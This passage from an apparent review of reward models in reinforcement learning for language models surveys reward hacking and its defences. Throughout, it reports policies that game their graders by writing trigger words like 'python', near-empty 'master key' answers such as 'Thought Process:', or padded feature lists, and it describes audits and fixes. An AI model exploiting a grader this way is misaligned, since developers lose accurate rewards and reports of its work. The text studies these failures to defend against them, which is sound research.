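| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |

"Let me verify" and "Reason step by" had almost the same association with wrong answers, but "Let me verify" was rarer, and the policy learned to answer correctly without using it. "Reason step by" was common enough for the reward to reinforce it, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt, which contained the phrase. The phrases associated with correct answers became more common along with those answers until the policy stopped improving.

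The checker's initial error rate can therefore be misleading. If few responses contain the trigger at first, the false-positive rate is close to zero and J is close to 1. By the end of training, the same checker may accept almost every wrong answer. In another experiment, the checker accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers than a checker that allowed errors in both directions, yet the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

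A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" earned the false reward 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but partly recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word. A correct answer always earned the reward, so answering correctly eventually earned more reward than writing "python".

Egashira and colleagues used an artificial task and chose the faults themselves, but the pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The same fault can ruin one policy and have no effect on another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault involving that word did not affect it.

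### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, accidentally found a false positive that a policy can learn to trigger. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comparing each response with a reference answer. The responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved far from its starting model despite a KL penalty. When the trained policy answered 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were only "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all the responses.

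The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions in mathematics and other subjects, using ten responses with no content that they called master keys. Each master key was a blank, a punctuation mark, or a phrase that normally introduces a solution. The table also gives each judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa).

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
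|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| RM-7B | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Average error rates can obscure the errors that matter most in training, because a policy needs to find only one response that the reward model wrongly accepts. Overall, general-verifier accepted fewer than 10% of the empty responses, but on AIME questions it accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time. Agreement with human graders was also a poor predictor of how often a model accepted empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, yet accepted more than four times as many.

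Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that only 1.2% of their attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-72B. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompt, since Huang and colleagues gave the judge only the two answers, while Zhao and colleagues also included the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the judge's acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. They suggest that a large model may solve the question itself and then compare its own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. Removing the question helped less on a set of general reasoning questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

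Having judges reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The proposed fix, Master-RM, adds examples of empty answers to the judge's training data. The researchers started with the 160,000 labeled responses that Su and colleagues used to train RM-7B. They then had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it wrong. A typical example mentions the need to find a median but doesn't give one. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new data, so the judge had learned more than a list of specific phrases to reject.

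RM-7B already resisted most of these responses, so the new examples removed a small remaining weakness. Zhao and colleagues also tested Master-RM only on fixed responses, not as the reward in a training run, where a policy could find other responses that Master-RM accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that fine-tuned judges on the tricks policies had found. The fine-tuning prevented the earlier collapses, but a new search found responses that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

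Whether a policy finds such a trick also depends on chance. In the same study, ten runs on MATH used the judge as it was before this fine-tuning and differed only in random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

### Overoptimization

Random errors have a constant rate, and exploitable ones can take over within a few hundred steps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton described a more gradual decline. They trained small proxy models on the preferences of a large gold reward model, optimized policies against the proxies and plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed

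gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to its starting value at d = 7.4. The researchers also tested a method that samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve was a parabola, d × (a − b × d). Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

These curves describe reward models that imitate another model's preferences, and they are now mainly of historical interest. On reasoning tasks, the proxy's and the oracle's scores can diverge more abruptly. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with a fine-tuned verifier, training looked normal for about 450 iterations before the scores diverged. A smooth function of distance can't predict when a policy will learn to exploit a specific flaw, such as a judge accepting an opening brace as a correct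 answer.

A reward computed by a program can also diverge from the true reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy had to infer a general rule from labeled examples, but the checker tested only whether its answer labeled those examples correctly. Policies learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule. The proxy and true rewards began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale.

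In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze how this kind of divergence grows. They assume that the checker accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The reward measures the share of responses accepted, so it can rise while correctness falls. For example, if the checker accepts 50% of a policy's responses and a tenth of those are wrong, 45% of all responses are correct. If it later accepts 70% and two fifths of those are wrong, only 42% of all responses are correct.

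Two effects can increase the share of accepted responses that are wrong. First, an update that makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones may increase the likelihood of accepted errors even more. Second, accepted errors are also rewarded, so they influence the next update more as they become more common. This feedback helps explain why a trick can spread suddenly after a long period of normal training.

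Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor can't tell from the training record alone whether the checker has accepted incorrect responses. The record contains prompts, responses and the checker's verdicts, and an accepted response produces the same record whether or not it is correct. The result applies to monitors with no other knowledge of correctness. A person who reads thousands of responses consisting of "Thought Process:" can see the problem because they know what an answer looks like.

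### Scoring every rollout with an exact oracle

In most experiments, the oracle is another model or a benchmark, and both can be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program could compute the true reward exactly. The policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each situation was described by ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. Only 124,416 situations were possible, so the program could check them all and find which features determined each decision.

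The true reward is high when an explanation includes the features that mattered and leaves out the others. If two features determined a decision and the explanation cites exactly those two, it scores 1. If it cites eight features including those two, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so the F1 score is 0.4. (The reward also has penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.)

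The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to write explanations, then trained it for 150 steps with the exact reward or one of several flawed versions. In every run, the exact program scored each rollout without affecting training. The average true reward on held-out rules was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds.

| Reward used in training | True reward after training | Steps with no learning signal |
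|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Exact, but with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Relevant features included, extra ones ignored | 0.692 | 75 |
| Cited features sufficient to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Exact, but with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |

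Reward hacking was clearest with the reward for citing sufficient features. In the first run, the policy's score under this reward reached 0.940 on held-out examples, while the true reward fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more features, because adding one could never make a sufficient set insufficient. The reward that ignored extra features had the same effect. Both rewards resemble the rubrics that led medical policies to write longer answers with more errors.

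Rewarding only the decision failed for a different reason, which is that nearly every rollout stated the right decision. The rewards were therefore equal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the policy had nothing to learn from in those steps. The version of the reward with a missing rule often gave the wrong score but did little or no harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly and GRPO uses only relative scores.

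Randomly misreading each of ten features 15% of the time left the policies below their starting score, about as low as the exploited rewards did, so random errors are not always mild. At that rate, the chance of misreading at least one feature is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. At 5% per feature, the policy still improved to 0.821.

Before training, the researchers also measured how often each flawed reward scored the worse of two explanations higher. In the original experiment, this ranking error did 2.3 times as much damage when the reward tended to overrate explanations as when it tended to underrate them. This comparison adjusts for how many steps gave the policy a learning signal. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but its 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

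The sizes of the effects also varied. Rewarding sufficient features did worse than the exact reward in all ten repetitions with different models and settings, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference and could not account for it. They used small models and one kind of task, so the experiment is better evidence about how policies exploit a reward than about how much damage to expect.

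### How much error training can tolerate

Researchers disagree about whether an imperfect checker is good enough or its errors are destructive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is good enough. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with rubrics, comparing up to twelve judge models as the source of the reward. Three stronger models scored the results. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight judge, scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost an estimated $0.45 with Gemma, against $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

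This is good evidence that developers can save money on judges, but weaker evidence that errors don't matter. A cheap judge can still be accurate, and training with the weakest judge in the study left a 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its starting score. Agreement with the stronger models also did not reliably predict which judges would produce good policies. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score of 0.76 and produced one of the best policies. Qwen3-8B had about the same F1 score, but when it judged a policy that also started from Qwen3-8B, the policy ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues did not analyze which errors the judges made, so the study can't show whether the policy had learned to exploit one of them.

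Experiments that deliberately add errors give a more direct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% using correct rewards. J averaged over questions was still positive, at 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. With half the questions reversed, J was zero and the policy did not learn, as the theory predicts.

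Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that the supposedly wrong data in some earlier experiments contained correct answers. When they collected a model's apparent mistakes to use as wrong reference answers, 16.4% were correct. They trained on the answers that were really wrong and found growing losses. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were.

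The type of error explains much of this disagreement. A wrong reference taken from the model's own mistakes rewards an answer the policy is already likely to give, every time the question appears, whereas random errors don't consistently reward any particular wrong answer. But the policy can't exploit references taken from the model's mistakes with a single trick, as it can with "python", because each question has a different wrong answer. The damage therefore grows with the number of wrong references instead of suddenly affecting the whole run.

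A loss of 9.8 points is still surprisingly small when every reference is wrong. Correct answers never earn a reward, so J can't be positive, and the theory predicts either no learning or collapse. Gains that don't depend on correctness probably explain part of the gap between this prediction and the result. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may also have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Experiments with this model can therefore make bad rewards look more useful than they are.

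Random errors lower scores much more in some experiments than in others, and the type of error does not explain the difference. When the reward is reversed on 30% of the questions, J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, both of which can prevent a policy from catching up. They also omitted a standard limit on the size of updates, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it recovered about 6 points.

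More computation does not necessarily make up for random errors. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with different error rates, and the gap in accuracy persisted when they increased the number of rollouts per prompt. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, false negatives did more damage than false positives in this study, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found on programming problems. Both results could be right, because false negatives remove more of the signal when most answers are correct, and GSM8K's grade-school problems are relatively easy.

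The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they affect individual responses or whole groups. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of training without errors, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalization may explain the difference. If all sixteen responses to a question are wrong, reversing every reward leaves them equal, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Reversing only one reward makes that response look like the group's only success, and GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9.

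## Testing a reward model and limiting its exploitation

Grading a few thousand fixed responses takes far less computation than a training run, so developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark before training with any of them.

### Benchmarks for learned verifiers

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 questions with reference answers, each with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people checked every question's responses. The answers are divided equally among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice selections and free text. A harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two on whether they were correct. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

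| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| RM-7B | 94.0 | 72.2 |
| xVerify-3B | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 76.0 |

The scores on the 1,000 hard responses are easy to misread because 709 of the responses are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The set also probably contains an unusually large share of mistakes by Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, because both were among the five models whose disagreements were used to select the responses.

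To see whether the scores predict training results, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics using GRPO, with rewards from Math-Verify or one of four language-model judges. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the judges with accuracies of 61% and 81% left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% and 95% improved it. The experiment doesn't show where between 81% and 92% the change occurs, or whether another policy would have the same threshold.

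The harm would be surprising if the judges' errors were random. Half the responses in VerifyBench are correct, so J, the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for wrong ones, is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 81% gives a J of 0.62, and even 61% gives 0.22. Random errors at those rates should only slow learning, so either the policy found errors it could trigger, or the judges were much less accurate on the training questions than on the benchmark. Yan and colleagues say that their benchmark can't identify reward hacking.

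A single accuracy figure also does not show the type of error. Math-Verify's 67% accuracy falls between those of the two harmful judges, but it is low largely because the program scores 55% on multiple-choice answers and 52% on free-text answers. In earlier experiments on mathematics, policies improved with Math-Verify as the reward.

Above some level, more accuracy may add little. Replacing Math-Verify with the far more accurate xVerify gained only 0.8 points, as an earlier section reported. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, separated the quality of the judge from the quality of its instructions. They trained Command R7B, a model from the company Cohere, to follow detailed instructions, with a reward equal to the share of checklist items that a judge marked as met. These are IFEval scores after 200 steps, from a starting score of 73.9:

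| Who wrote the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| No model (the prompt's true constraints) | 85.9 | 86.6 |

A judge six times as large helped considerably when the checklist was poor, but hardly at all when it was exact. A program that checked the constraints directly gave 87.2. The judge therefore caused little of the remaining loss when the checklist was good.

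### Benchmarks for preference reward models

Reward models that score responses without a reference need a different test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the model four responses to a prompt, and the model has to score the one correct response highest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them.

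Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it selects responses. They took 16 responses per prompt from one language model and, for each of 113 reward models, kept the response it scored highest. The quality of the selected responses correlated strongly with the benchmark score (0.87).

Benchmark scores were much less predictive of policy quality under reinforcement learning. When 17 reward models were used to train policies with PPO, those with very poor scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies, and these had either started from a different base model than the policy or been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe and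 apply it to their own base model.

A reward model that selects among 16 responses scores only the output of a fixed policy. During training, the policy changes and moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. The PPO comparison probably understates this difference between selection and training, because it used each run's best intermediate checkpoint, which excluded any later decline.

Optimizing for the benchmark may be counterproductive. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. A high score is also weak evidence that a reward model can recognize correct answers. When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answers, four reward models that had scored 88.5% to 93.3% on RewardBench picked the correct response in only 62% to 70% of VerifyBench's pairs. Two domain-specific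 models with lower RewardBench scores did so in 76% and 78%.

Newer benchmarks test narrower judging tasks, such as Kong and colleagues' proof-grading test. Gupta and Joshi describe another, RubricEval (2026), which tests verdicts on single rubric criteria. On the harder half of RubricEval's disputed items, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85%, where 50% is chance.

### Auditing the policy's current responses

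A fixed benchmark can't show how well a reward model will judge responses the policy hasn't yet learned to write. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong one's. They recommend measuring the false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at least at the start and end of training.

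An audit needs prompts that the policy doesn't train on and a grader more trustworthy than the one supplying the reward. Every 50 steps, say, the current policy answers the prompts and both graders score the same responses. Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses per audit:

| | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 400 | 480 | 380 |
| Correct but rejected | 100 | 40 | 20 |
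| Wrong but accepted | 100 | 130 | 420 |
| Wrong and rejected | 400 | 350 | 180 |
| Proxy reward | 50% | 61% | 80% |
| Oracle reward | 50% | 52% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 27% | 70% |

At step 100, the proxy gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong, but its false positives and false negatives cancel, so the proxy and oracle rewards are equal. An audit that tracked only the gap between the two rewards would miss these errors. By step 300, the gap is 9 points and the false-positive rate has begun to rise. The oracle reward has increased from 50% to 52%, but its standard error with 1,000 responses is about 1.6 points, so the increase could be chance. By step 500, the policy is clearly worse.

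A reasonable rule is to stop training when the proxy reward has kept rising over several audits and the oracle reward has not, then return to the checkpoint with the best oracle score. The developer should grade that checkpoint again on new prompts, since the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Twenty audits require 20,000 trusted gradings, far fewer than the 512,000 rewards computed in a run of 1,000 steps with 512 rollouts each.

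Developers can also use the trusted grader's verdicts during training. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an accurate one at regular intervals. When the faulty checker would have caused a plateau, using the accurate one every ten steps reduced the effect to a delay. Preventing collapse required an accurate reward every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

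Moya and colleagues propose a correction that requires auditing only some of the accepted responses. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, A and B, and one is wrong. An update that makes B less likely helps if B is wrong but does harm if A is wrong. The verifier's record doesn't show which answer is wrong, so B has to be audited to find out. Their method adds an update computed from the audited labels, which works if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reinforcement of accepted errors. In an experiment with a language model, it reversed a decline in correctness that was occurring as reward rose.

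### When the trusted grader is also a model

If the oracle is a language model, the two rewards may agree closely because the policy is improving or because it is fooling both graders. Liu and colleagues' policies were clearly fooling both. The rules they invented also deceived the gold judge, so the audit would have shown excellent results.

A developer can make the oracle less likely to share the proxy's errors by giving it a reference answer that the proxy lacks, or by having it grade without the rubric that supplied the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel graded without that rubric and preferred the untrained model. The developer can also check correctness directly by adding some questions with known answers to the audit, at least for tasks of that kind.

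People should also read some of the outputs. A trick that earns a high reward spreads until it appears in a large share of responses, so a small sample will probably include it. If 5% of responses contain a trick, someone who reads 60 random responses has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The reader may still fail to recognize it. A lone opening brace is easy to notice, but a non-expert can miss a false step in a doctoral-level proof.

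### KL penalties and gradient regularization

The KL penalty protects better against a trick when the trick is rare and the question is easy. Suppose the starting model writes a lone opening brace once in a million responses, and the judge always accepts it. On a question that the starting model answers correctly 30% of the time, the optimal policy described in the first section raises the probability of correct answers and of the brace by the same factor, so the brace stays extremely rare.

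If the algorithm doesn't normalize rewards, then on a question that the model gets right once in ten million attempts, the optimal policy writes the brace 2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 91% of the time with β = 0.04. A weak penalty therefore leaves the reward model open to exploitation on hard questions, and the behavior can spread to easy ones because the model uses the same weights for every question.

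The penalty has often failed in practice. Liu and colleagues' policies exploited score-only judges at all four penalty strengths tested, and Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into empty answers despite a penalty. The penalty also requires running the frozen reference model on every response, and it limits real improvement as well as exploitation.

Gradient regularization restrains training in another way. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective:

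J(θ) − (λ/2) · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J(θ) is the expected reward for a policy with weights θ (not Youden's index), and λ sets the strength. The penalty favors regions where small changes in the weights hardly change the reward. The hope is that a high score there depends less on some narrow peculiarity of the reward model. Computing the penalty's own gradient takes extra computation at every step.

A policy can also settle in a flat region where every response contains the same trick, and the penalty would not distinguish this region from a flat region of correct answers. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that regularization using only the policy and the verifier can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses.

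### Ensembles and their shared errors

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, usually by averaging them or taking the lowest. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates should score lower with the others.

The benefit depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If n judges have the same correlation ρ between each pair of votes, their average is about as reliable as that of

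n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. An earlier section mentioned nine leading judges that were worth about two independent votes. By this formula, their correlation is about 0.44, and an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3 votes. Nine judges cost nine times as much as one and provide little more than two would if their errors were unrelated.

Weighting the votes to allow for shared errors may recover some of the loss. In one of two studies that Gupta and Joshi describe, such a method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two of the empty answers that fool single judges. In the other, aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap to independent votes. Neither study trained a policy against the combined score.

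### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier makes each kind of error, simple algebra can undo the average effect. A backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J

where J is again Youden's index. Take the language-model checker from the previous section, with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a J of 0.502. An accepted response now earns 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. Averaged over the checker's errors, a correct response earns exactly 1 and a wrong one exactly 0.

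The correction makes the reward accurate only on average. Any wrong answer that the checker accepts gets a higher reward than before, and dividing by J magnifies the noise, tenfold if J is 0.1. GRPO's normalization removes any constant shift or scaling, so it would cancel the correction. Developers therefore have to apply the correction to the advantages after normalization.

A second version, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimated that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that when errors depended on format, accuracy reached 31.2% with this correction and 20.4% without it. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, correcting real reward models improved results on mathematics by up to 6.7 points.

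Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. The forward correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Neither correction has been tested on false positives that the policy could learn to trigger, and an error rate measured at the start of training would be useless in that case.

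### Retraining the judge, and policies that judge themselves

Retraining can remove the particular errors that a policy has found, as Master-RM did for empty answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges were fine-tuned against discovered tricks, and the average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42. But other tricks still worked, so one repair is unlikely to last. RLLM's judge worked best when it was trained on the policy's own responses, which suggests collecting new labels as the policy changes, though the need for those labels is the main drawback.

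Dash and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the same model is both policy and judge, so every update changes both. The model can then raise its reward either by writing better responses or by marking checklist items as met more leniently. Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, a failure they call always-yes collapse.

The proposed remedy, Soft-SVeRL, judges each checklist item several times and adds two terms to the training objective. The first trains the model as a judge, using items with known labels and items from its own recent responses. An item from a recent response is labeled as met if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and as unmet if at most 37.5% are, and items in between are left out. The second term penalizes "yes" votes, but only on responses that failed the checklist as a whole, because a broader penalty would also suppress deserved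 "yes" votes on good responses.

| Self-judging policy after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Known labels, 3 votes, strong penalty | 74.8 |
| Known labels, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 75.6 |
| With its own recent responses added | 76.3 |
| The same, with 8 votes | 77.0 |

The safeguards prevented collapse in these runs, but the gain was only 3 points, compared with 10 or 11 after 500 steps with an external judge. The runs were also too short to show whether the safeguards only delay collapse, since the collapse without them was measured over 400 steps. The method still needs labels from outside the model. The task was instruction following, where a judge can often see whether a requirement is met without hard reasoning.

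Outside labels seem to matter in other forms of self-grading too. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that rewarded the policy for agreeing with its own majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately rather than at random.

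### What random rewards can achieve

Suppose a policy improves after training with a new reward model. It may have improved for reasons unrelated to the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, demonstrated this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same questions but with increasingly uninformative rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
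| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each response) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only 7.7 points of Qwen's 29.1-point gain required a reward that depended on the response. Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards. On the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others, which changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

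Researchers disagree about why random rewards help at all. On average, they give every response an advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel. In their 2026 revision, Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its ceiling of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

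One such habit is writing Python code while reasoning, even though the model can't run it. The share of responses containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. If those accuracies had stayed fixed, raising the share to 90% would have added only about 8 points to overall accuracy, and raising it to 100% would have added about 11.5. At least about 10 points of the 21.4-point gain must therefore have come from something else.

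Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping can't provide a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which helps only in some cases. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they attribute to model strength, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. The Llama result matters more because QwQ comes from the developers of Qwen.

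A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama 3.1 8B. In its contamination test, described earlier, the Qwen model completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening text. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

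The starting score may also have been too low. In the same paper, Qwen's official chat format sharply reduced the base models' accuracy, so part of any later gain could come from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained policy should at least beat its untrained version when that version is given a good prompt and a few worked examples, which are easy to add.

These explanations can all be partly right, and the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. More recent work supports the idea that random rewards bring out existing ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

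### Controls for a claim of improvement

Whichever explanation is right, an accuracy gain alone is poor evidence for a reward model. Each control below tests one alternative explanation:

| Comparison | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with a good prompt and examples | The starting score was too low |
| Same training with random rewards | Any training brings out the same ability |
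| Same training with a reward for format | The policy learned to write answers the scorer can read |
| Same training with the existing reward | The new prompts or extra steps caused the gain |
| A policy from another model family | The effect depends on one model's earlier training |
| Questions newer than the model | The model remembered the answers |
| Several random seeds | The result was luck |

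The random-reward run gives the most information for the money because it needs no judge. If it gains 20 points and the new reward model gains 22, the reward model has contributed about 2 points. That difference could be noise, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points on a 500-question test at 70% accuracy.

Few studies run the full set of tests. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the share of questions solved at least once in several attempts, because a policy can become more consistent on questions it could already solve while losing the ability to solve others. In one set of runs that rewarded majority answers, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, yet their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.
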